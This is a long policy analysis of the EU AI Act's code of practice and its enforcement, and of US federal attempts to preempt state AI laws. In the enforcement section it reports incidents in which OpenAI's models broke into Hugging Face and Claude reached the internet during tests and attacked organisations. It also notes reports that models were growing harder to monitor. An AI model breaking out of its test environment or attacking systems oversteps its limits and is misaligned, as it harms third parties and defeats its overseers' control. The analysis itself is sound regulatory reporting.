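The shorter list of risks caused the biggest political dispute. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They objected that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and called it undemocratic to narrow a law through a code. Their objection had some merit, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. But the same definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a small model can discriminate in hiring as easily as a large one.

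Under the final text, developers must look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This answers part of the objection, but each developer decides for itself whether any risk it finds is serious enough to assess fully. The final text also no longer lists automated AI research, the use of models to speed up the development of better models, separately. It treats it as an ability that may contribute to other risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, still included automated AI research in a briefing to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

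The rules on external assessment are firmer than the first draft's but have two broad exceptions. A developer can skip external testing if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also proceed without a tester if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code's external testers examine the model itself, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol. Examining the model is more useful for finding a dangerous ability that the company has missed.

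Incident reporting requirements became clearly stronger. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or rights. The five-day category includes the theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. SB 1047's single 72-hour deadline was stricter than all of these except the two-day one.

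Before release, a signatory must set levels of unacceptable risk, test the model against them, and hold it back if the risk is too high. The chairs kept these requirements from the first draft to the last. But each company sets its own levels, and the code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a release. The company must send its safety report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the office has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The Future Society, a think tank that took part in the drafting, complained that the regulator would learn about a dangerous model only when the public could already use it. Late reporting weakens the outside check, but it reduces safety little if the company tests its models honestly.

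### Who had access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. They found that developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had attended special workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to large online meetings, where they typed questions into a polling tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The groups also criticised the Commission for hiring a consultancy with commercial ties to Microsoft to help run the process.

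The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This contradicts its own description of the process, which promised developers workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. This is reasonable, because only developers know how long certain tests take, and a voluntary code that none of them would sign would have been of little use. With the third draft, the Commission also announced workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

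The investigation is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence. No document like Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 shows which company asked for which change to the code. The chairs said the third draft was more streamlined and reflected written comments from all sides. Still, the timing is consistent with industry pressure. In February 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called the requirements unworkable and said Meta would not sign, and Google's Kent Walker called the code a step in the wrong direction. The third draft, with its shorter list of risks, appeared the next month.

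The US government also lobbied against the code. In April, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing against adopting the code in its existing form. A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter. The letter cannot explain the cuts in the third draft, which had come out six weeks earlier. The Commission did not abandon the code, and the letter could have influenced only the final text, which restored part of the list of risks but narrowed external assessment.

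Rightsholders objected that the code was too weak. In March, a coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' groups said that having no code would be better than adopting the third draft. They complained that the draft asked developers only for reasonable efforts to respect copyright, whereas the Act required compliance. In July, about 40 organisations called the final code and its accompanying documents a betrayal of the Act's aims. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, said that the final code still imposed a disproportionate burden.

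In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause. Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, was open to a delay. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties for general-purpose models. The next day, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, refused, saying there was no grace period and no pause.

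### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

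OpenAI and Google had both opposed SB 1047, but they signed a European code that covers many of the same issues. The Act bound them whether or not they signed, and signing gave them a clearer idea of what would satisfy the regulator. A voluntary code with no statute behind it could not have given them that clarity. Meta refused to sign and so avoided the code's particular commitments, but it must still persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

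Despite Regnier's statement, signatories did get something like a grace period. The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This leniency had limited effect, because the Act gave the Commission no power to investigate or fine any model developer during that year. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties began in August 2025 but became enforceable only in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

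The AI Office spent the year in what the European Commission, on its help page for the Act, calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff received information from developers and pressed them to improve their methods. The Commission describes these dialogues as its first tool of choice and planned to intensify them after August 2026, keeping formal powers for cases in which talking was not enough. It also states that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it. In the two-firm example, this approach works if each firm believes that a fine will follow when talks fail, but the firms have to guess whether it will until the AI Office has fined somebody.

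### The Digital Omnibus

Before those powers took effect, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, proposed amendments to the Act, which the Commission presented as simplification. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text it had agreed with the member states, and the amendments came into force on 27 July.

The omnibus did not change the safety duties of model developers. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for most of these systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The official reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. According to the guide, the omnibus also weakened the duty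 on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, and they must now take measures to support that understanding instead. But the omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

By the two tests for amendments, the delay is partly a correction, because companies would otherwise have faced duties that they had no agreed way of meeting. But it also gives companies less to do for 16 months, and the EU could have kept the date and issued temporary guidance. The delay did not lower the minimum safety requirements for frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly noted during the negotiations that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over model developers.

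One part of the omnibus strengthened supervision of the same companies. The AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as the text marked up by Osborne Clarke shows. It therefore oversees OpenAI's chatbot as well as the underlying model. It can carry out on-site inspections for these systems, a power that the articles on models do not mention.

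The Commission does not depend on national authorities to enforce the rules on models, which matters because national enforcement has been slow. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), introduced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. But the office itself has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026)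 reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

The first real test had already come from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics, reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been about the timing.

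The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

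Virkkunen described some of those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It did not send these questions to every advanced developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

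External testing and security are among the areas where the code gives companies the most discretion, so companies' answers to requests about them could show whether they use that discretion responsibly. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

On 11 September the Commission made a stronger threat. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

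According to Uuk's summary, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) found that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. But the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. The Commission could argue that a developer whose model breaks out of a test has assessed those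 risks badly.

A court would have to decide how the exemption and the duty fit together, and the answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale or went on sale later. A ruling that the exemption applies would leave a serious gap in the minimum standard, because a model that escapes human control can do damage before its developer sells it. If the duty applies instead, companies may have to satisfy European regulators about experiments in American laboratories on models they never release in Europe, which the drafters of the exemption presumably wanted to avoid.

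By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to open one in December or possibly January. A spokesman said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Some campaigners want the EU to go much further. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and another group, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, published an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU itself to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare.

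### Why the Act is hard to repeal and easy to soften

Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so repealing the Act would first need its agreement. A majority in the European Parliament would then have to vote for repeal, as would at least 15 of the 27 national governments, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission, the Parliament and the national governments could therefore each block repeal.

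The veto points protect a rule only as long as at least one of the institutions involved is willing to defend it. In the omnibus, the Commission, the Parliament and most governments all wanted to delay the high-risk rules, and they pushed the delay through in under eight months. The same negotiations left the duties on model developers intact, even though more than 40 companies had asked a year earlier for those duties to be paused.

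Fewer people have to agree to change the Act's details than to repeal it. The Commission can alter the threshold of 10^25 training operations by a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Blocking the change takes a majority in one of those bodies, whereas repealing the Act takes majorities in both. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, models between the two figures would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. That could be sensible once cheap computing has made such models ordinary, but it could greatly weaken the rules if some of them were still dangerous.

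The code is even easier to change. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage its review and adaptation, and no parliament has to vote on the result. Standards bodies, where companies usually supply many of the experts, will write the technical standard that eventually replaces the code. Developers that meet the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit the code does not offer. How the standard is drafted may therefore matter more than how the code was drafted, although far fewer people are likely to watch the process. The Commission also writes guidelines on whom the rules cover. The July 2025 guidelines set, for example, how much a company must retrain somebody else's model before it takes on a developer's duties.

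The Commission has the most discretion in enforcement. The Act allows it to demand documents, test models and impose fines, but does not oblige it to do any of these in a particular case. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may be the fastest way to fix a problem, or a way to quietly drop a case against an American company when the US government complains. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because much of the evidence would be confidential.

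EU legislators left most of the detail of the AI Act's rules for frontier models open, and did not insulate the rules in the way that Terry Moe's theory predicts. They had some reason to leave it open, since a detailed law from 2024 would not have anticipated models that break into other companies during tests. This discretion also lets the Commission make the rules stricter without a new law. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study the Commission published in October, interprets the code's commitment on internal responsibility for risk. It turns a short passage about who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks risks into a detailed checklist for developers. Its recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why to the AI Office.

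## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, from May 2025

Repealing the EU's AI Act would require the agreement of the EU's own institutions, but Congress can override an American state's laws even if the state's legislature, governor and voters all want to keep them. Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, when few of those laws had taken effect. They failed twice that year, and President Trump then pursued a similar result by executive order. By December 2026 Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, but Colorado had replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while the Justice Department was challenging the original in court.

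### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium began as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The text, as copied in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. It also barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to Sullivan's *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025).

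The ban applied to existing laws as well as new ones. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reported that it would have made more than 20 laws unenforceable in California alone. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score would fit that definition.

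The House text exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. To be exempt, any other law had to meet all three of these conditions: its main purpose was to make AI easier to use, it imposed no requirements on AI that it did not also impose on comparable technology, and its fees were reasonable. Some supporters said that this protected general laws, such as those against fraud. *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), found no support for that claim in the text, because the conditions were joined by "and" and a fraud law does nothing to make AI easier to use.

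Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53. Under the Byrd rule, as Weil explains, each provision of a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that fails this test can still qualify if it is a necessary condition of one that passes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, usually settles these questions before the bill reaches the floor.

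Weil thought the House text clearly broke the rule. In 2021 the parliamentarian had rejected a minimum wage increase because its main purpose was labour policy, even though it would have changed federal wages, benefit payments and tax receipts. A ban on state AI laws had a much weaker connection to the budget. It was also hard to argue that the Commerce Department needed states to stop regulating AI for a decade before it could update its computers.

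Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore linked the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays states to build internet networks. Reason (2025) reported that the committee published this version on 5 June and that the parliamentarian accepted it on 21 June. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, pointed out that its central sentence still applied to every state, even those that took no broadband money. Cruz revised the text after the parliamentarian raised concerns, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). The 25 June version called the ban a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the funding.

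A funding condition also helped with a constitutional problem. The House text set no federal rules for AI companies that could have justified overriding state rules, but Congress can attach conditions to money it offers states.

Accounts differ on how much money the Senate version put at risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it affected only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that courts would probably apply the condition to all $42.45 billion in the programme. They also thought companies could enforce the ban themselves, because courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the 1978 airline deregulation law. A company accused of breaking a state AI law could then have used the ban as a defence, even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

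### The compromise and the vote of 99 to 1

Cruz negotiated a final version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It shortened the pause to five years and applied it only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million (Congressional Record, 2025). Split equally among 50 states, that is $10 million each, so California could have kept its AI laws by turning down a small sum. A state that took the money and then enforced an AI law risked losing much more, because the text let the Commerce Department withdraw the state's "grant funds" and did not limit this to its share of the new money.

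The compromise also broadened the exceptions. It replaced the House's "and" with "or", so a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify. It named several kinds of law that states could keep enforcing, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. But it protected these laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have claimed that almost any law it disliked imposed such a burden.

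Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying in a statement quoted by Alvarez that it could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the agreement terrific and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Governor Newsom and left-wing groups. He then withdrew the compromise, said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested dropping the whole section by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate removed the section by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The vote took place early on 1 July, but the Record lists it under 30 June because the sitting ran overnight.

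Senators were less opposed to preemption than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, as did Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had told Fortune (2025) in May, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Once the compromise had collapsed, a vote for the ban could achieve nothing. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also attributes its defeat to the way Cruz drafted it to fit the budget rules, not to near-unanimous support for state laws.

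Still, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their states had useful AI rules, and others worried about losing broadband grants. The budget bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, so its managers could not risk losing a vote over a side issue.

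Few of these opponents were defending safety rules for frontier models. Blackburn's speech was about children and performers, whom the states had protected while Congress failed to pass its own bills. Because the moratorium covered nearly all state AI law, laws on catastrophic risk were protected by the popularity of laws on other subjects. They might not have this protection if Congress tried again with a ban limited to frontier models, since musicians, parents' groups and most Republican governors would have much less reason to object.

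### The defence bill

The second attempt came in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Members who dislike an addition have to accept it or vote against a bill that funds and directs the military. According to S&P Global (2025), Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium by this route or by executive order. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Even if that figure were right, it would not have solved the Byrd rule problem in June, since the parliamentarian had found the minimum wage's large budget effects incidental.

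A defence bill does not go through reconciliation, so preemption now needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside the Republican party. A moratorium offered Democrats no federal rules to replace the state laws they would lose. Some Republicans also remained opposed. PYMNTS reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, both publicly opposed adding the ban. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah objected to preemption too, and IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* also lists Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

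Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium, most likely because the moratorium's backers lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the bill's managers had nothing to gain by putting the bill at risk. The filibuster makes a federal AI safety law hard to pass, but in this case it protected state laws.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made a "minimally burdensome" national framework the policy of the United States and directed several agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passed one.

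An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Unlike an act of Congress, it cannot override a state law. Agencies can write regulations that displace state law, but only where Congress has authorized them to. Trump acknowledged this limit in his order by directing agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". The order could still make state AI laws more expensive to keep, by having federal lawyers challenge them in court and by threatening the states' funding.

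The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggested that the task force argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. Both arguments are difficult to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. There were also few federal AI rules for state laws to conflict with.

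The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Frontier safety laws are more vulnerable to the disclosure objection, because California's SB 53 and similar laws work largely by requiring developers to publish how they manage risks.

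States on the list would lose part of their broadband money, the "non-deployment" funds left over from building networks. The order also told agencies to consider putting conditions on other grants. A state that already had an objectionable law could agree not to enforce it while receiving the money. The order revived, without a vote in Congress, a method that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The method's legal weakness is that Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it.

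The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order came closest to directly threatening frontier safety laws, which mostly require disclosure and reports. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as radio, telephone and cable, so its authority over AI models is doubtful. The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when its ban on deceptive conduct overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

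| Instrument | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; involved in cases in Colorado and Minnesota; no ruling that a state AI law is invalid |
| List of onerous laws | 11 March | Unpublished in late June, and apparently still unpublished |
| Notice on broadband funds | 11 March | Unpublished in late June, and apparently still unpublished |
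| FCC disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in late June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Draft put out for comment on 1 July |
| Proposal for Congress | None | White House framework published on 20 March |

Jung reported the missed deadlines in June. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) named an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts of the previous year, which suggests that the Commerce Department had still not produced its list. Without the list, no state had lost broadband money under the order. But states had no decision to challenge in court, and they had to guess which of their laws might cost them funding.

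The Justice Department acted on the order in August 2026 by supporting a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point without becoming a party to the case. Trump's order said that the proposal for Congress should leave state child safety laws alone, but this exception did not cover the task force, which was free to oppose a law that protects children as well as adults.

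### How Colorado came to rewrite its law

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) was the only state law that Trump's order specifically criticised. The Act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending or housing. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess their systems' effects, tell people when they used AI, and offer a way to appeal. According to the order, the Act might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

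xAI's lawsuit of April 2026, which the Justice Department joined, halted enforcement of the Act within three weeks. Jung calls this the task force's first win. The court's order followed the state's own agreement to pause enforcement, however, and Colorado rewrote the Act before any court ruled on the claims against it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, 35 days after xAI had sued and 47 days before the original Act was due to take effect.

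The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Companies therefore have fewer obligations and face less legal risk if their systems discriminate.

A state can have good reason to give in even when it expects to win in court. Suppose it values its law at 100 and a weaker replacement at 60, has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and would spend 5 on the case. Defending the law is then worth 65, slightly more than the replacement. If defending it also carries a 50 per cent chance of losing federal grants worth 40, that value falls to 45, and the state does better to rewrite the law even though a court would probably uphold it. If the state has doubts about the law and values it at only 80, defending it is worth 51 even with no grants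 at risk, so the state will rewrite it to avoid the lawsuit.

Colorado Governor Polis expressed reservations when he signed the Act in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses complained throughout about the cost of complying. In August 2025, four months before Trump's order, legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on changes. The legislature's regular session ends in May, so spring 2026 was its last regular chance to change the Act before the new starting date. Colorado would probably have changed the law even without the lawsuit.

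The lawsuit nevertheless weakened the Act's defenders in those negotiations. Until April, they could refuse a bad compromise and wait, because without a deal the 2024 Act would take effect on 30 June. Once the court had blocked enforcement, waiting left them with a law the state could not use, and their opponents had less need for a deal. This gave the challengers much of what a court victory would have given them, although it is impossible to tell how much stricter the replacement would otherwise have been.

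The threat did not deter every state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, within days of Trump's order. The governor was willing to defend the newly negotiated law, while Colorado's governor had wanted changes to his state's law for two years. Federal pressure is likely to do the most damage to laws that already lack firm support in their own states.

### The FTC's proposed statement

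On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as implicitly overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The reasoning is that a company may deceive its customers if it obeys a state law that makes it change a model's truthful output. Because federal law bans deceptive business practices, the company could not then follow both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

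EPIC told the FTC on 31 July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but unlike a statute or formal regulation, it does not bind states or courts. A judge could find the agency's reading persuasive but would still have to decide whether the state and federal laws conflict.

They may not conflict, because a hiring tool's ranking of applicants is a recommendation, and a company that adjusts it to avoid discrimination has not necessarily told anyone anything false. The argument would be stronger against a law that required a chatbot to misstate facts. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the FTC's main example was out of date by July because Colorado had repealed the law.

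Companies could still cite the official statement against future laws on discrimination, and a legislature might drop a clause to avoid the argument. The statement threatens frontier safety laws much less, because testing a model for its ability to help build a weapon, or reporting its theft, does not make its answers less truthful.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually argue first that a "patchwork" of state laws is costly to comply with. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* reviewed 136 state AI laws from a single year. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, because even a company with few customers needs lawyers to read each law and staff to document compliance. If this costs $100,000 a state and 30 states have such laws, a company would pay $3 million. That is a negligible amount for a company that spends billions on training,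 but it could put a start-up that has raised $5 million out of business. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) criticised the moratorium as written, but agreed that preemption could in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler.

Laws can also contradict each other. One state might order developers to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators can study accidents, while another orders them to delete conversations after 30 days. A company serving both states would have to run two systems or leave one of the states. If the laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. But developers cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest state in effect decides what people in the other 49 can use. If California's rule is too strict, Texans lose useful products even though they can't vote in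 California's elections, and if the United States is in a close race with China, the delay hurts the whole country. Congress represents everyone affected and can weigh these harms against the danger from AI.

Congress has not done so, and supporters of Trump's order saw this as a reason for the president to act. *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, republished by the free-market R Street Institute, quotes the institute's Adam Thierer calling Congress a "dysfunctional mess." He thought the White House was seeing how much it could do alone about conflicting state laws.

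The argument about start-ups is weak against frontier safety laws, which cover a few companies that train the largest models and can afford lawyers in every state. Alvarez concedes that smaller firms' concerns may have some basis but argues that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption. She also notes that the industry has often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given it uniform rules. If state laws impose contradictory duties, she expects Congress to step in, as it did in the 1990s when courts disagreed about whether websites were liable for what their users posted.

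The argument about voters in other states is harder to answer, and it is strongest for frontier models. But it supports a national safety rule, which neither the moratorium nor the executive order supplied. Under the moratorium, neither Texans nor Californians would have had any protection from state or federal AI safety laws. A pause can make sense if Congress will soon fill the gap, but ten years is a very long time in this field. Alvarez points out that a ban starting ten years earlier would have begun before anyone had built a large language model. Hung (2026) distinguishes a federal law that displaces conflicting state rules from one that threatens to leave no room for "any local voice".

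The disagreement depends partly on whether Congress would be more likely to act if the states could not. Supporters of preemption can argue that it would, because state laws let Congress avoid a difficult subject. Companies' incentives suggest the opposite. A developer facing several state laws has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. Once a moratorium has removed the state laws, the developer already has uniformity and any federal safety rule would only add to its costs, so it would have good reason to lobby for Congress to do nothing.

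Some supporters of preemption would keep certain protections. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's order, wants a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Frontier safety laws consist largely of transparency rules, so by this reasoning they are among the state laws that most deserve a federal equivalent. On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the leading House bill, proposed floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws stand.

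## The state frontier laws that did pass, 2025 to 2026

Three states passed safety laws for frontier AI developers while Congress argued about whether states should regulate AI at all. Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. All three rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The laws prohibit it from releasing a dangerous model only if its own framework does. In December 2026 only California's law was in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

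### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), highlights two of the report's proposals, testing by independent experts and protection for employees who warn the authorities.

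The approach responded to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Companies hold much of the evidence that would help legislators choose, so a law that makes companies disclose it can be useful even if nobody yet knows which precautions to require.

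Senator Scott Wiener was already sponsoring SB 53, a smaller bill. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to cover safety disclosures by the largest developers. He credited the experts' recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The experts' report also helped him politically, since Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had asked for.

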